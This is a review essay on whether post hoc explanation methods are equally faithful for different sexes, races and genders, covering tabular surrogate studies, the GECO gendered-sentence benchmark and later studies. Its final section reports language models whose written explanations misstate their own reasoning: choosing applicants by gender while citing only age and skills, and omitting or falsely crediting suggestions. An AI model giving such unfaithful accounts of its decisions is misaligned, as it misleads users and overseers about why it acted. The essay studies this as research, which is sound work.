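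The same surrogates' mean residuals for men and women differed by only 0.8 points, so by the theorem they would have given almost the right parity gap for the model's probabilities. LIME must have made many small errors that changed decisions. If the model gives a man a probability of 0.51 and LIME gives him 0.49, the decision changes but the residual is only −0.02. Women's incomes are easier to predict in this dataset, so their probabilities may lie further from the 0.5 threshold, and small errors would then change fewer of their decisions. Part of the 20.6 points may therefore reflect how close men are to the threshold rather than how badly LIME approximates the model for them.

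### Why SHAP showed no gap

When SHAP used all the features, its fidelity gap between groups was zero on every dataset. SHAP's scores and a base value always add up to the model's output for the person being explained. Balagopalan and colleagues measured the fidelity of local surrogates only at that person, so SHAP reproduced every decision and had 100 percent fidelity for every group.

Suppose a lending model gives an applicant a score of 0.53. SHAP starts from a base value of 0.48 and gives income +0.10, debts −0.09 and years in the job +0.04, which add up to 0.53. An explanation that gave postcode +0.05 and everything else zero would also add up to 0.53, even if the model ignored postcodes. An exact sum therefore doesn't show whether the contributions are right, or equally right for men and women.

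The guarantee no longer holds when the explanation uses fewer features, as explanations for ordinary users often do. If the bank shows only income and debts, the scores add up to 0.49 and imply a refusal. On the intensive-care data, SHAP had clear gaps by sex when the researchers limited the number of features, and LIME's gaps also grew.

LIME's fidelity at a single point can also be misleading. Its gaps between groups shrank when the altered copies of a person were spread very widely, because the copies closest to the person then dominated the fit and LIME matched the model almost perfectly at that point. That match is not evidence that LIME's linear model describes how the output changes nearby, which is what its coefficients are supposed to show.

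### Proxies and other possible causes

The models never received sex or race, so any real gap in fidelity must involve proxies. If the other features contained no information about sex, men and women would have the same mix of feature values. The surrogate's errors depend only on those values, so fidelity would be equal apart from chance. But a proxy such as height, which reveals a good deal about sex, produces no gap if the surrogate is equally accurate for tall and short people.

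Balagopalan and colleagues found that the other features predicted the protected one better than chance on all four datasets. They then kept only features that individually carried no information about it. On the law-school data, the resulting models gave everyone the same prediction, which any surrogate can copy. On the intensive-care data, they kept ten features, and the accuracy gaps of the global surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. This is weak evidence, because the gaps were already small and the new models predicted death for only about 3 percent of patients. The decision tree still had AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points.

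They also suggest that fidelity gaps are largest where the model is least fair, but whether this holds depends on how fairness is measured. The neural network for reoffending had a parity gap of about 22 points, larger than those for Adult and law school, but its surrogates had small fidelity gaps. The pattern fits better if fairness means equal accuracy. The networks' accuracy differed between groups by 11 to 12 points on Adult and law school, and by about 2 points on the other two datasets. This may be because people near the decision threshold are harder both for the model to classify and for a surrogate to match, but four datasets are too few to test this.

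Training fairer models gave mixed results. On the law-school data, training a neural network against a second network, which was trained to predict race from the first network's predictions, reduced the parity gap from 14 to 9 points. The decision tree's accuracy gap between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but its AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

Unequal group sizes in the training data could also contribute to the gaps. The researchers retrained the models after repeating members of the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. LIME's gap between groups for neural networks fell from 12.2 to 6.7 points on the law-school data, but barely changed on Adult (20.6 to 19.1) and rose on the reoffending data (2.4 to 4.6). A shortage of women in the data should not directly harm LIME's surrogate, which learns from artificial points around one person, so any effect has to come mostly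 through the model.

### Changing one property of the data at a time

Real datasets differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes disparities in explanations. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) generated artificial data on 20,000 people in two equal groups and changed one property at a time. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks, with and without the group as an input, and explained them with LIME. The table gives the largest gap between groups for each property. All of these gaps occurred with neural networks.

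| Property | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|
| One group is rare in the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a relevant feature | 1.6 |
| The training data cover only part of one group's range (covariate shift) | 4.5 |
| A feature affects the outcome differently in each group (concept shift) | 27.6 |

When the network did not receive group membership as an input, the gap was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5 or 50 percent of the training data. Even 5 percent was about 700 people, and the same rule determined the outcome in both groups, so what the network learned from one group also applied to the other.

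This link does not hold under concept shift. In the simulation, a feature L always raised the chance of a good outcome for the advantaged group. For the other group, its effect was the same (a coefficient of 0.5), mildly opposite (−0.5) or strongly opposite (−1.5). As the effect went from mildly to strongly opposite, the gap rose from 3.7 to 27.6 points for a network without group membership as an input, and from 1.5 to 5.9 points for a network with it.

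Proxies probably explain why removing the group worsened the results. The researchers generated L as 0.3 times a second feature C, plus 0.7 for members of the advantaged group, plus noise. L − 0.3C therefore averages 0.7 in the advantaged group and 0 in the other, so a network can largely infer the group from L and C if its predictions depend on it. Its output then has to bend sharply between the two groups, which a linear surrogate can't reproduce. Mhasawade and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly.

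Logistic regression had gaps below one point under the same concept shift. With only L and C as inputs, it can't represent an effect that is positive for one group and negative for the other. Its explanations were accurate for both groups partly because the model had missed this real pattern, so a small gap is not a good reason to prefer a model.

The researchers also used Adult, where some results were the opposite of those in the simulation, although their abstract describes the effects of concept shift and omitted features as consistent between the two. Under concept shift, withholding the group increased the neural network's gap in the simulation, but withholding sex on Adult reduced it from 7.8 to 6.7 points. Omitting a relevant feature also increased the gap in the simulation, but omitting nationality on Adult reduced it from 8.3 to 7.0 points. The researchers could not vary the strength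 of concept shift in real data, so the Adult results show that gaps occur where there is concept shift, not that concept shift causes them.

The size of the gap on Adult also differs between the two studies. When the training data contained equal numbers of men and women and sex was not an input to the neural network, LIME's gap was 19.1 points in the 2022 study and 6.7 in the 2024 study. The networks had different numbers of layers, and LIME used 5,000 altered copies in one study and 1,000 in the other. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters, but a fidelity gap can't be attributed to a dataset and an explanation method alone.

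### Retraining the surrogate

If a surrogate matches the model it explains less well for some people, giving those people more weight may help. Balagopalan and colleagues did this for LIME with a method called Just Train Twice. They fitted a linear model to altered copies of a person's data, then fitted a second one that gave more weight to the copies on which the first disagreed with the model being explained. The method doesn't require knowing anyone's sex or race, which is useful because the artificial copies have neither.

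The AUROC gaps for neural networks fell on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. Only the improvement on Adult was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10 percent threshold. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained on Adult.

For the decision tree, they repeated members of smaller groups in the surrogate's training data until all groups were equally large. This did not help on most datasets, and it substantially widened the gap for logistic regression on the intensive-care data. The approach assumes that the smallest group has the worst explanations. If men have the worst explanations on Adult, giving women more weight could widen the gap.

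### Measures other than fidelity

Checking whether a surrogate makes the same decision as the model is a narrow test of an explanation. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared explanations across groups on several other properties. They used credit and school performance data divided by sex, and reoffending data divided by race. They explained logistic regressions and neural networks with six methods: LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input) and MAPLE, another local surrogate.

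Their measures were:

- Faithfulness, in two versions. For logistic regression, they counted how many of an explanation's top five features were also among the five largest weights in the model. For both types of model, they added noise to all features outside the top five and recorded how much the probability changed, with smaller changes counting as better.
- Stability: how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.
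- Consistency: how much it changes when the same method runs again on the same input.
- Sparsity: how many features receive more than a negligible score.

Of 162 combinations of measure, method, model and dataset, 30 showed a statistically significant difference between groups, compared with about 8 expected by chance at the 5 percent threshold. This is evidence of real differences, but it is weaker than it appears, because the five trials for each combination used overlapping splits of the same data and some methods are almost the same calculation. For logistic regression on the credit data, for example, the gradient and SmoothGrad gave the same p-value on the noise test, 0.032.

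Integrated gradients differed between groups in 33 percent of its combinations, SHAP in 30 percent and LIME in 11 percent. SHAP's result is consistent with its zero gap in the other study, because scores can add up to the right total for everyone and still highlight the wrong features more often for one group.

However, comparing SHAP values with the model's weights can understate how faithful SHAP is. Suppose a model's score is 2 × income + 1 × savings, with both features measured as differences from the average. For someone with average income and savings 3 above average, SHAP correctly assigns 0 to income and 3 to savings, although income has the larger weight. If such people are more common in one group, that group gets a lower faithfulness score even though its explanations are no worse.

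The noise test has a similar problem. It can show a difference between groups even when the explanations are equally good, although Dai and colleagues state that a difference in faithfulness always indicates a fault in the explanation method. For logistic regression, the gradient ranks the features by the model's weights, so everyone gets the same, correct ranking. Yet in their own results on the credit data, the test showed a significant difference between men and women for this method. This is probably because probabilities change fastest near 0.5. If noise raises a person's raw score by 0.4, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.60, but one of 0.95 rises only to 0.97. A group with more people near 0.5 will therefore do worse on this test.

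Dai and colleagues point out that differences in sparsity are not necessarily a fault. A model may use more features for one group than for the other, and forcing the explanations to be equally short would then make them less faithful.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) turned this approach into a public benchmark. Half of its 22 measures score faithfulness or stability, and the other half compare those scores between two groups. The paper reports results by sex for logistic regression on the credit data and Adult, using a version of the noise test. Gradient times input had the smallest difference between men and women on both datasets, but the researchers found it weaker than other methods on faithfulness and stability, so a small difference can mean that explanations are equally poor for both sexes.

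Some of the scores behind these comparisons look unreliable. On Adult, the gradient and SmoothGrad both ranked the features exactly as the model's weights do. The noise test depends only on which features rank highest, so it should give both methods the same score. But SmoothGrad scored 0.082 (lower is better), while the gradient scored 0.391, worse than the 0.282 for a random ranking. The software may have treated negative scores differently in the two cases.

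### A simulated admissions officer

Balagopalan and colleagues used a simulation to estimate what a fidelity gap might cost. An admissions officer sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, together with an explanation, and tries to admit those who will pass. The officer's chance of being right depends on the model and the explanation:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
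|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The left-hand column comes from an experiment in which people judged beer reviews with LIME's help. The researchers chose the values in the right-hand column themselves, assuming that a poor explanation makes people doubt a correct prediction but also helps them notice a wrong one.

The researchers kept average fidelity at 85 percent and widened the gap between the sexes until fidelity was 100 percent for one and 70 percent for the other. If the model is right for 95 percent of applicants, the figures in the table imply that the officer's accuracy would then differ between the sexes by about 0.8 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the gap would lead to wrong decisions for over 200 of the more than 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year.

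The simulation illustrates a possible harm but can't show that it exists, because the researchers assumed that poor explanations lead to worse decisions when the model is right. If the model were right less than 52 percent of the time and the other figures stayed the same, the group with poor explanations would receive better decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment with real decision-makers could test the assumption.

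### Small groups and intersections

The most worrying figure in these studies, 21.4 points, comes from a test set of about 2,000 students in five racial groups, so some of the groups may be small. If a surrogate matches the model for 75 percent of 20 people, the 95 percent margin of error is about 19 points, compared with about 8 points for 100 people. The gap from average is measured for whichever group did worst, so it tends to exaggerate differences when some groups are small.

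The variation between the study's five repetitions probably doesn't reflect this uncertainty. On three of the datasets, the logistic regression's accuracy was the same in every repetition to a tenth of a point, which suggests the researchers used the same test set each time. Their significance test is also easy to pass. The gap between groups is an absolute value, so it is almost always positive, and five positive values, however small, give p = 0.03 in a one-sided Wilcoxon test.

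Smaller groups still, such as Black women, went untested because there was too little data. Equal fidelity by sex and by race does not guarantee equal fidelity for such groups. Suppose four groups are equally large and the surrogate's fidelity is as follows:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95% | 75% |
| Black | 75% | 95% |

Men, women, Black people and white people all have an average fidelity of 85 percent, so comparing by sex alone or race alone would not reveal the 20-point differences in the table. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, describes a recent measure for groups defined by both sex and race. The measure gives extra weight to the worst results and pulls the unreliable estimates for small groups towards the overall average. Pulling estimates towards the average reduces false alarms,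 but it may also hide a real problem in a very small group.

### Whether fidelity should be equal

Equal fidelity is a questionable target by itself, because the easiest way to reach it may be to make some explanations worse. Suppose one surrogate has a fidelity of 95 percent for men and 85 percent for women, and another has 80 percent for both. The second has no gap but is less faithful for both groups. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest it may be better to choose the surrogate with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group, which would mean choosing the first surrogate here. This seems a better rule than equal fidelity, although a bank that followed it would still have to tell women that their explanations are less reliable.

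Popoola and Sheppard propose a different standard, that people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same explanation whatever their group. In their example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in a protected feature, but counts debt more heavily against one of them. This standard makes sense for models but is a poor one for explanations, because a faithful explanation should show that the model weighs debt differently for the two applicants. A method that gave both the same reasons would hide the unequal treatment.

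They also argue that equal attributions are not enough if one group is less able to understand the explanation or act on it. None of the experiments here measured how well each group could do either. A developer can also make a model look less reliant on a protected feature than it is, so even an explanation that matches the model's decisions equally well for every group can't prove that the model is fair.

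## Explanation quality for male and female sentences in language models

A table can record sex in a column, but in a text, gender may appear in a pronoun, a first name or a noun such as "actress", or only by implication, as when a job applicant mentions captaining the women's rugby team. A sentence can also mention both a man and a woman, as in "He takes her to a hospital", and someone then has to decide whose gender to use when labelling it as male or female.

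Sorting texts by keyword is unreliable. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) used demographic keywords to infer which groups were involved in cases at the European Court of Human Rights. It warns that these words are often legal concepts in such cases, and that a case can involve a group without containing its keywords, or contain the keywords without involving the group. Writing each sentence twice and changing only the gender is a more controlled approach.

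### Sentence pairs with a known answer

Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026), in *GECOBench*, built such a dataset, called GECO. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books and rewrote each in a male, a female and a non-binary form. They did this in two ways:

| Version | Words changed | Male form | Female form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-ALL | All gendered words | He touches the heart of his uncle. | She touches the heart of her aunt. |
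| GECO-SUBJ | Only words for the subject | He touches the heart of his aunt. | She touches the heart of her aunt. |

The classifier has to predict the gender of the sentence or of its subject. The male and female forms differ only in their gendered words, so an accurate classifier must use those words. They therefore serve as a known correct explanation, much like the planted cues in the beer reviews.

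*GECOBench* uses one of the scores from *XAI-TRIS*, the share of the attribution that falls on features known to be relevant. If "she" receives 90 percent of the attribution, "her" none and an irrelevant word the rest, the score is 0.9, so missing "her" does not by itself lower the score.

The known answer is less certain for GECO-SUBJ. In "He takes her to a hospital", the network must distinguish the subject from "her", and it may use the verb and word order to do this. A faithful attribution could then assign some importance to "takes", which the benchmark would count as an error. The non-binary forms have a similar problem because "touches" becomes "touch" after "they", so the verb is also a clue.

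### Retraining different parts of BERT

Wilming and colleagues wanted to know whether gender stereotypes BERT had learned in its original training would distort the explanations. They divided BERT into its embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens), its attention layers and the classifier on top, and trained different parts on GECO. They also trained a small network with a single attention layer from scratch.

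| Parts trained on GECO | Accuracy, GECO-ALL | Accuracy, GECO-SUBJ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| Classifier | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Classifier, new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Classifier, existing embeddings adjusted | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Classifier, embeddings and attention adjusted | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small network from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

Integrated gradients was the best method on every version of BERT. Most methods put less than a quarter of the attribution on the gendered words in GECO-SUBJ. No method matched a baseline that doesn't use the network and scores each word by its covariance with the label.

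On GECO-ALL, the explanations were better for the two versions with new or adjusted embeddings and unchanged attention layers than for the version with only a new classifier or the version with everything adjusted. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender bias that affects the attributions. For example, a biased network might associate "kitchen" with a female subject, although the word is equally common in male and female sentences in GECO.

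This is possible, but other explanations also fit the results. In the preprint of *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), the version with every part adjusted used a learning rate 2,000 times smaller than the version with only the classifier and embeddings adjusted, so the embeddings in the fully adjusted version may have hardly changed. The small network had the best explanations, and Wilming and colleagues point out that it had not been trained on biased text. But it also has far fewer layers than BERT, which could make it easier to explain.

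A more direct test would check whether the rest of the attribution falls particularly on words like "kitchen", as it should if stereotypes are the cause. In the preprint's example sentence, several methods assigned some attribution to every token, including the full stop, which has no gender stereotype.

### Five language models, six methods and seven measures

*GECOBench* mainly reports averages over all the sentences, so it doesn't show whether explanations are better for one gender. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations for the two genders directly. They used BERT, the much smaller TinyBERT, RoBERTa-large, GPT-2 and FairBERTa, which Meta trained on text with altered gender words to reduce bias.

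They explained these models with the gradient, integrated gradients, a version of each multiplied by the input, LIME and SHAP. Their seven measures were:

- Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which delete words.
- Soft versions of both, which blank out part of each word's vector in proportion to its score.
- The Gini index, which measures how concentrated the attribution is on a few words.
- Sparsity, the share of words that score above 0.1.
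- Sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation that a slight change to the input can cause.

Besides the male and female sentences of GECO, Dhaini and colleagues used two other datasets. For Stereotypes, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,675 pairs such as "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" and the same sentence about a man. The task is to say whether a sentence expresses a stereotype, and in this pair only the sentence about the woman does. COMPAS contains records of US criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend. The researchers turned each record into a line of text, such as "0 priors, score factor 0, under 45, under 25, other race, female". These records are not in pairs, and 81 percent describe men.

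The researchers trained each model five times on each dataset, scored the explanations of the test sentences, and tested whether male and female scores differed. They ran 5,040 tests, including those from a later experiment on models trained from scratch. They report a significant difference in 72.4 percent of the tests, and one of at least 0.2 standard deviations in 54.8 percent. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random sentence of the favoured gender scores better than a random sentence of the other about 56 percent of the time.

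The counts in the paper's tables add up to 3,515 significant results, or 69.7 percent, instead of the 3,647 in its text. The discrepancy is too small to matter for the main result. The same tables give these shares for the models that had been trained on other text before:

| Measure | GECO | Stereotypes | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Soft versions of both | 98% | 17% | 40% |
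| Gini index | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| Sparsity | 49% | 40% | 57% |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 53% | 55% |
| All seven | 83% | 48% | 55% |

Dhaini and colleagues expected the most gaps on GECO, fewer on Stereotypes and the fewest on COMPAS, because gender matters less to each successive task. Significant gaps were by far the most common on GECO, as expected, but were slightly more common on COMPAS than on Stereotypes.

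Across the six methods, the share of tests with a gap of at least 0.2 ranged from 49 percent for integrated gradients to 60 percent for integrated gradients times input.

The models differed more. On COMPAS, RoBERTa had significant gaps in 29 percent of tests, compared with 48 to 69 percent for the others. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may reduce the problem, but RoBERTa's result is not evidence for this, because the model had apparently learned to give everyone the same prediction. According to their accuracy figures, it identified every case of one outcome and none of the other in all five runs. FairBERTa had relatively few gaps on Stereotypes (33 percent) but many on GECO (79 percent).

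### Many tests and unused pairs

Dhaini and colleagues ran 5,040 tests and don't mention correcting for that number. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a study of written explanations, adjusts its p-values for multiple tests. At the 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about 252 significant results in 5,040 tests. Dhaini and colleagues found more than ten times as many, so the missing correction can't account for the overall pattern. It matters more for individual results, such as a gap that was significant in only one run out of five.

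The tests are also far from independent, since they reuse the same sentences and models. On Stereotypes, some of the five runs seem to be copies of each other. For FairBERTa, the effect sizes reported for comprehensiveness, sufficiency, the Gini index and sparsity were the same in every run to two decimal places, so five significant results there should be counted as one.

The statistical test, which Dai and colleagues had also used, treats the male and female sentences as two unrelated groups. This ignores the main advantage of GECO, its paired sentences, although each sentence has a number that links it to its counterpart. Suppose three male sentences score 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, and their female counterparts score 0.78, 0.48 and 0.18. The female sentence is slightly worse in every pair, but the two groups overlap almost completely, so an unpaired test would show little difference.

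A paired test would therefore probably have found more gaps. It would also have shown which sentences cause them. For example, a gap that came mostly from pairs in which "his" becomes "her" would point to a particular word rather than to gender in general.

### Do the explanation methods cause the gaps?

Gender bias in the models' pretraining text could have caused the gaps. To rule this out, Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from random weights on GECO alone. Significant gaps appeared in 83 percent of these tests, the same share as for the pretrained models. Since GECO is balanced, they conclude that the explanation methods themselves can contribute to the gaps. In their introduction, they go further and call the methods the main influence.

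The experiment shows that a gap can arise without biased training text. But the explanation methods may not be the cause, because gender is also the class label in GECO. Every female sentence belongs to one class and every male sentence to the other, so any gap between the genders is also a gap between the classes. A network can treat two classes very differently even if the data are perfectly balanced.

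For example, a network could learn to answer "female" if it finds "she" or "her", and "male" otherwise. It would be right every time. Suppose an explanation correctly identifies the gendered words in both forms of a GECO sentence, and a removal test deletes them:

| Sentence | Probability of the right answer | After deletion | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is cynically false about her childhood. | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
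| He is cynically false about his childhood. | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The two sentences are identical after the deletion, and the network assigns "male" a probability of 0.95. The explanations are equally good, but the female sentence gets an excellent score and the male sentence a terrible one because the network defaults to "male". This resembles the trouble most methods had in indicating a missing watermark in Zhou and colleagues' bird photographs.

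Several of the study's results fit this account. By the formulas in the paper, a high score is good on both soft measures, although the text describes low soft sufficiency as better. If a method explained female sentences better, those sentences should tend to score higher on both measures. Instead, the gaps on the two measures were nearly equal in size but opposite in direction. For the gradient method with RoBERTa on GECO-SUBJ, the average gaps were 3.10 and −3.04 standard deviations.

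A default answer would produce this pattern. Blanking out parts of the input pushes the network towards its default. If the default is "male", the output changes little for male sentences, which gives them high soft sufficiency and low soft comprehensiveness. The output changes a lot for female sentences, which gives them the opposite scores. Dhaini and colleagues report differences in the same direction, both for the models trained from scratch and for the others.

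The direction of the gap could also change between runs. For the gradient method with GPT-2 on GECO-SUBJ, one of the soft measures had a significant gap in all five runs, but the effect sizes averaged 0.29 with a standard deviation of 3.90, so some runs must have strongly favoured male sentences and others female ones. The method and the sentences were the same each time, so the difference must come from what the network learned in each run. Dhaini and colleagues observe that the direction of the faithfulness gaps depends more on the model than on the explanation method.

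### Words that are not equivalent

Another possibility is that the gendered words differ in ways that have little to do with gender. "Her" is more ambiguous than the male forms because it corresponds to both "his" and "him". In GECO-SUBJ, "him" usually refers to someone other than the subject, but "her" could refer to either person. "He" is also more common than "she" in most large collections of English text, so a language model may have learned more about it.

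Training from scratch removes differences from earlier training, but not the ambiguity of "her". This ambiguity could even influence which answer becomes the default, since one frequent word may be easier to learn than two rarer ones.

Accuracy also differed between the genders in some cases. On GECO-SUBJ, RoBERTa classified 89.5 percent of male sentences and 97.3 percent of female sentences correctly, with large variation between runs, although Dhaini and colleagues describe the differences as very small. The faithfulness measures are based on the probability of the correct class, so their scores can differ between the genders when the model makes more mistakes on one.

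### What Stereotypes and COMPAS add

The other two datasets could help distinguish between these explanations, because gender is not officially the label in either. Gaps in the soft measures appeared in 98 percent of tests on GECO, but in only 17 and 40 percent on the other two. This suggests that most of the soft gaps on GECO came from the difference between the classes, as expected if the default-answer account is right.

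The Stereotypes dataset would be a good test if it contained equal numbers of stereotypes about men and women, but Dhaini and colleagues don't report how many there are of each. The examples they gave Claude were all about women, such as surprise at an articulate woman doctor. If most of the resulting stereotypes are about women too, a classifier could do well by answering "stereotype" for every female sentence, and gender would again be almost the same as the label. TinyBERT, the smallest model, classified every test sentence correctly in all five runs, which would be easy if the pronoun gave the answer. However, soft gaps were rare, which is a reason to doubt that gender and label match so closely, since a dataset that worked just like GECO should have had more of them.

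On COMPAS, men and women both appear in both classes, so gender is not the label. Gaps were still common, so a link between gender and class label can't fully explain them. The male and female records describe different people, who differ in their number of earlier offences, for example, and the gaps may reflect these differences. Similarly, the fidelity gaps in tables may partly reflect how close each group is to the decision threshold. The ambiguity of "her" can't be the cause, because the records indicate gender only with the words "male" and "female".

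Dhaini and colleagues didn't create pairs for COMPAS because nobody knows whether an otherwise identical person of the other gender would have reoffended. That is a good reason not to train on such pairs, but a researcher could still change "male" to "female" in a test record and compare the explanations of the model's two predictions, since this doesn't require knowing the true outcome.

### Evidence that the method matters

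Some comparisons vary only the explanation method and keep the network and sentences fixed, so the model can't be the only cause of differences in the results. On GECO, the concentration of RoBERTa's explanations differed between male and female sentences in all 10 runs with LIME and all 10 with SHAP, but in none with the gradient. For FairBERTa on Stereotypes, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.44 standard deviations better for male sentences, while SHAP's was 0.29 standard deviations better for female sentences.

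However, these results don't show that LIME or SHAP is unfair to one gender. If a network has a default answer, a method that deletes words will be affected by it, while a method that looks only at slight changes to the input may not be. The comprehensiveness test also deleted every word that scored above a threshold, instead of a fixed number of words, so two methods can get different results because one led to more deleted text than the other.

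Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, provide clearer evidence that attributions can favour some words for no good reason. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of full stops and commas with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so an unbiased method should rank both marks first equally often, at any position. On ModernBERT, the gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. A method could similarly favour "she" over "he", which would produce a gap between the genders without any gender bias in the training data.

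### An experiment that would separate the causes

Gender has to matter to the task without being the answer. One way to arrange this is to add "today" or "yesterday" to each GECO sentence and make the label depend on both words:

| | "today" | "yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| "she" | Class A | Class B |
| "he" | Class B | Class A |

Each class now contains as many male as female sentences, but a network must use the gendered words to do better than chance. Researchers could compare each sentence with its counterpart of the other gender, separately for sentences explained as class A and as class B. If the gaps on GECO came only from the difference between the classes, they should disappear in this comparison.

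If gaps remain, the next step would be to replace "he" and "she" with two invented words and train the networks from scratch. Gaps of the same size between the invented words would show that gender was not the cause. If gaps appear only with the real words and only in pretrained models, the likely cause would be what those models had learned about gender.

Studies should test whether the explanation method contributes by comparing the scores with the best and worst that any ranking of the words could achieve, as Edin and colleagues did for whole models. A male sentence that scores 0.03 would then not count as badly explained if 0.03 is its best possible score. The analysis could follow Kamp and colleagues, who trained each model with ten random seeds and separately measured how much the preferences varied between seeds, how far they were from an even distribution, and how much each method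 differed from the others.

As a simpler check, researchers could mask the gendered words in GECO and see which gender each existing network predicts. If the direction of the gap depends on whether a network predicts "male" or "female", this default prediction is the likely cause.

### Other languages, genders and groups

Even a clear result on these datasets would apply only to a narrow range of text. All the sentences are in English, where gender appears mainly in pronouns and some nouns. In Spanish or German, articles and adjectives can also show it, so an explanation could highlight more words that indicate gender. Dhaini and colleagues compared only male and female sentences, leaving out GECO's non-binary ones. GECO's sentences have at most 30 tokens and the COMPAS records are short lists, whereas a medical report may mention the patient's sex once in several pages. The largest model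 has 355 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, and every task has only two classes.

Gender is also the only protected feature in the study. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compared eight groups targeted by hate speech, using posts in which people marked the words that justify the label. With BERT and integrated gradients, the explanations agreed most with the marked words for posts about women (0.58) and least for posts about refugees (0.47). The gap is 0.11, although the paper gives it as 0.08.

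They then trained a RoBERTa model to predict both the label and the marked words, and to make it hard to tell from its internal vectors which group a post was about. Agreement for the eight groups then ranged only from 0.60 to 0.63. This is an improvement in plausibility, but it doesn't show that the explanations became equally faithful. The posts about different groups also differ in their wording and in how consistently people marked them, so unlike GECO's pairs, they can't be used to measure the effect of changing only the group.

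## Written explanations by large language models compared across social groups

An attribution scores every feature, so a reader can look up the weight it gives to sex or age. A written explanation names only a few factors. It can leave out something that influenced the decision (an omission) or cite something that didn't (a false attribution). Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call such explanations incomplete and unsound. The length and tone of written explanations can also differ between groups, even when every stated fact is correct.

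How researchers can check a language model's written explanation depends on what it explains. If the model decides on a loan and then gives its reasons, researchers have no record of the true reasons to compare them with. They have to change the application, for example by swapping the applicant's sex, and see whether the decision changes. If the model instead describes attribution scores for another system's decision, such as SHAP scores for a bank's loan decision, researchers can compare the text with the scores. A match shows only that the model described the scores accurately, since the scores may misrepresent the bank's system.

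### Stereotyped answers with other reasons

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) drew attention to omissions in models' explanations. Their test, as Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Walk the Talk?*, used questions about two people that the text didn't contain enough information to answer. Turpin's team added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing, which a model that chose by stereotype could cite as its reason. They found that models gave stereotyped answers with explanations that never mentioned the stereotype.

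Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Asked 100 times, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

They also reran Turpin's task on three later models, using 30 questions. One question was which of two volunteers at a bake sale (a rich man checking the oven or a low-income man asking for help with the measurements) is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answer, and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect.

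The omission did not hide a stereotype in this case. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose and cited the ambiguity of the question. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Mentioning wealth apparently made it more cautious, perhaps because of safety training.

### Counting both errors

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish four cases:

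| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor changed the answer | Correct | Omission |
| Factor didn't change the answer | False attribution | Correct |

They point out that some earlier tests counted only the cases in the top row. A model that mentioned every factor every time would have scored perfectly on those tests.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured both errors in eleven leading models. They asked 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end by naming any supplied information their answer depended on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in the four tries without it. It counted as non-influential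 if the model answered differently when given the suggestion, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four tries without it. They left out the cases in between.

The table shows five of the models. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Model | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
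| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.50 |

A test that counted only omissions would have ranked GPT-5 mini first of the eleven models, but it had the fewest mostly because it credited the suggestion whether or not the suggestion mattered.

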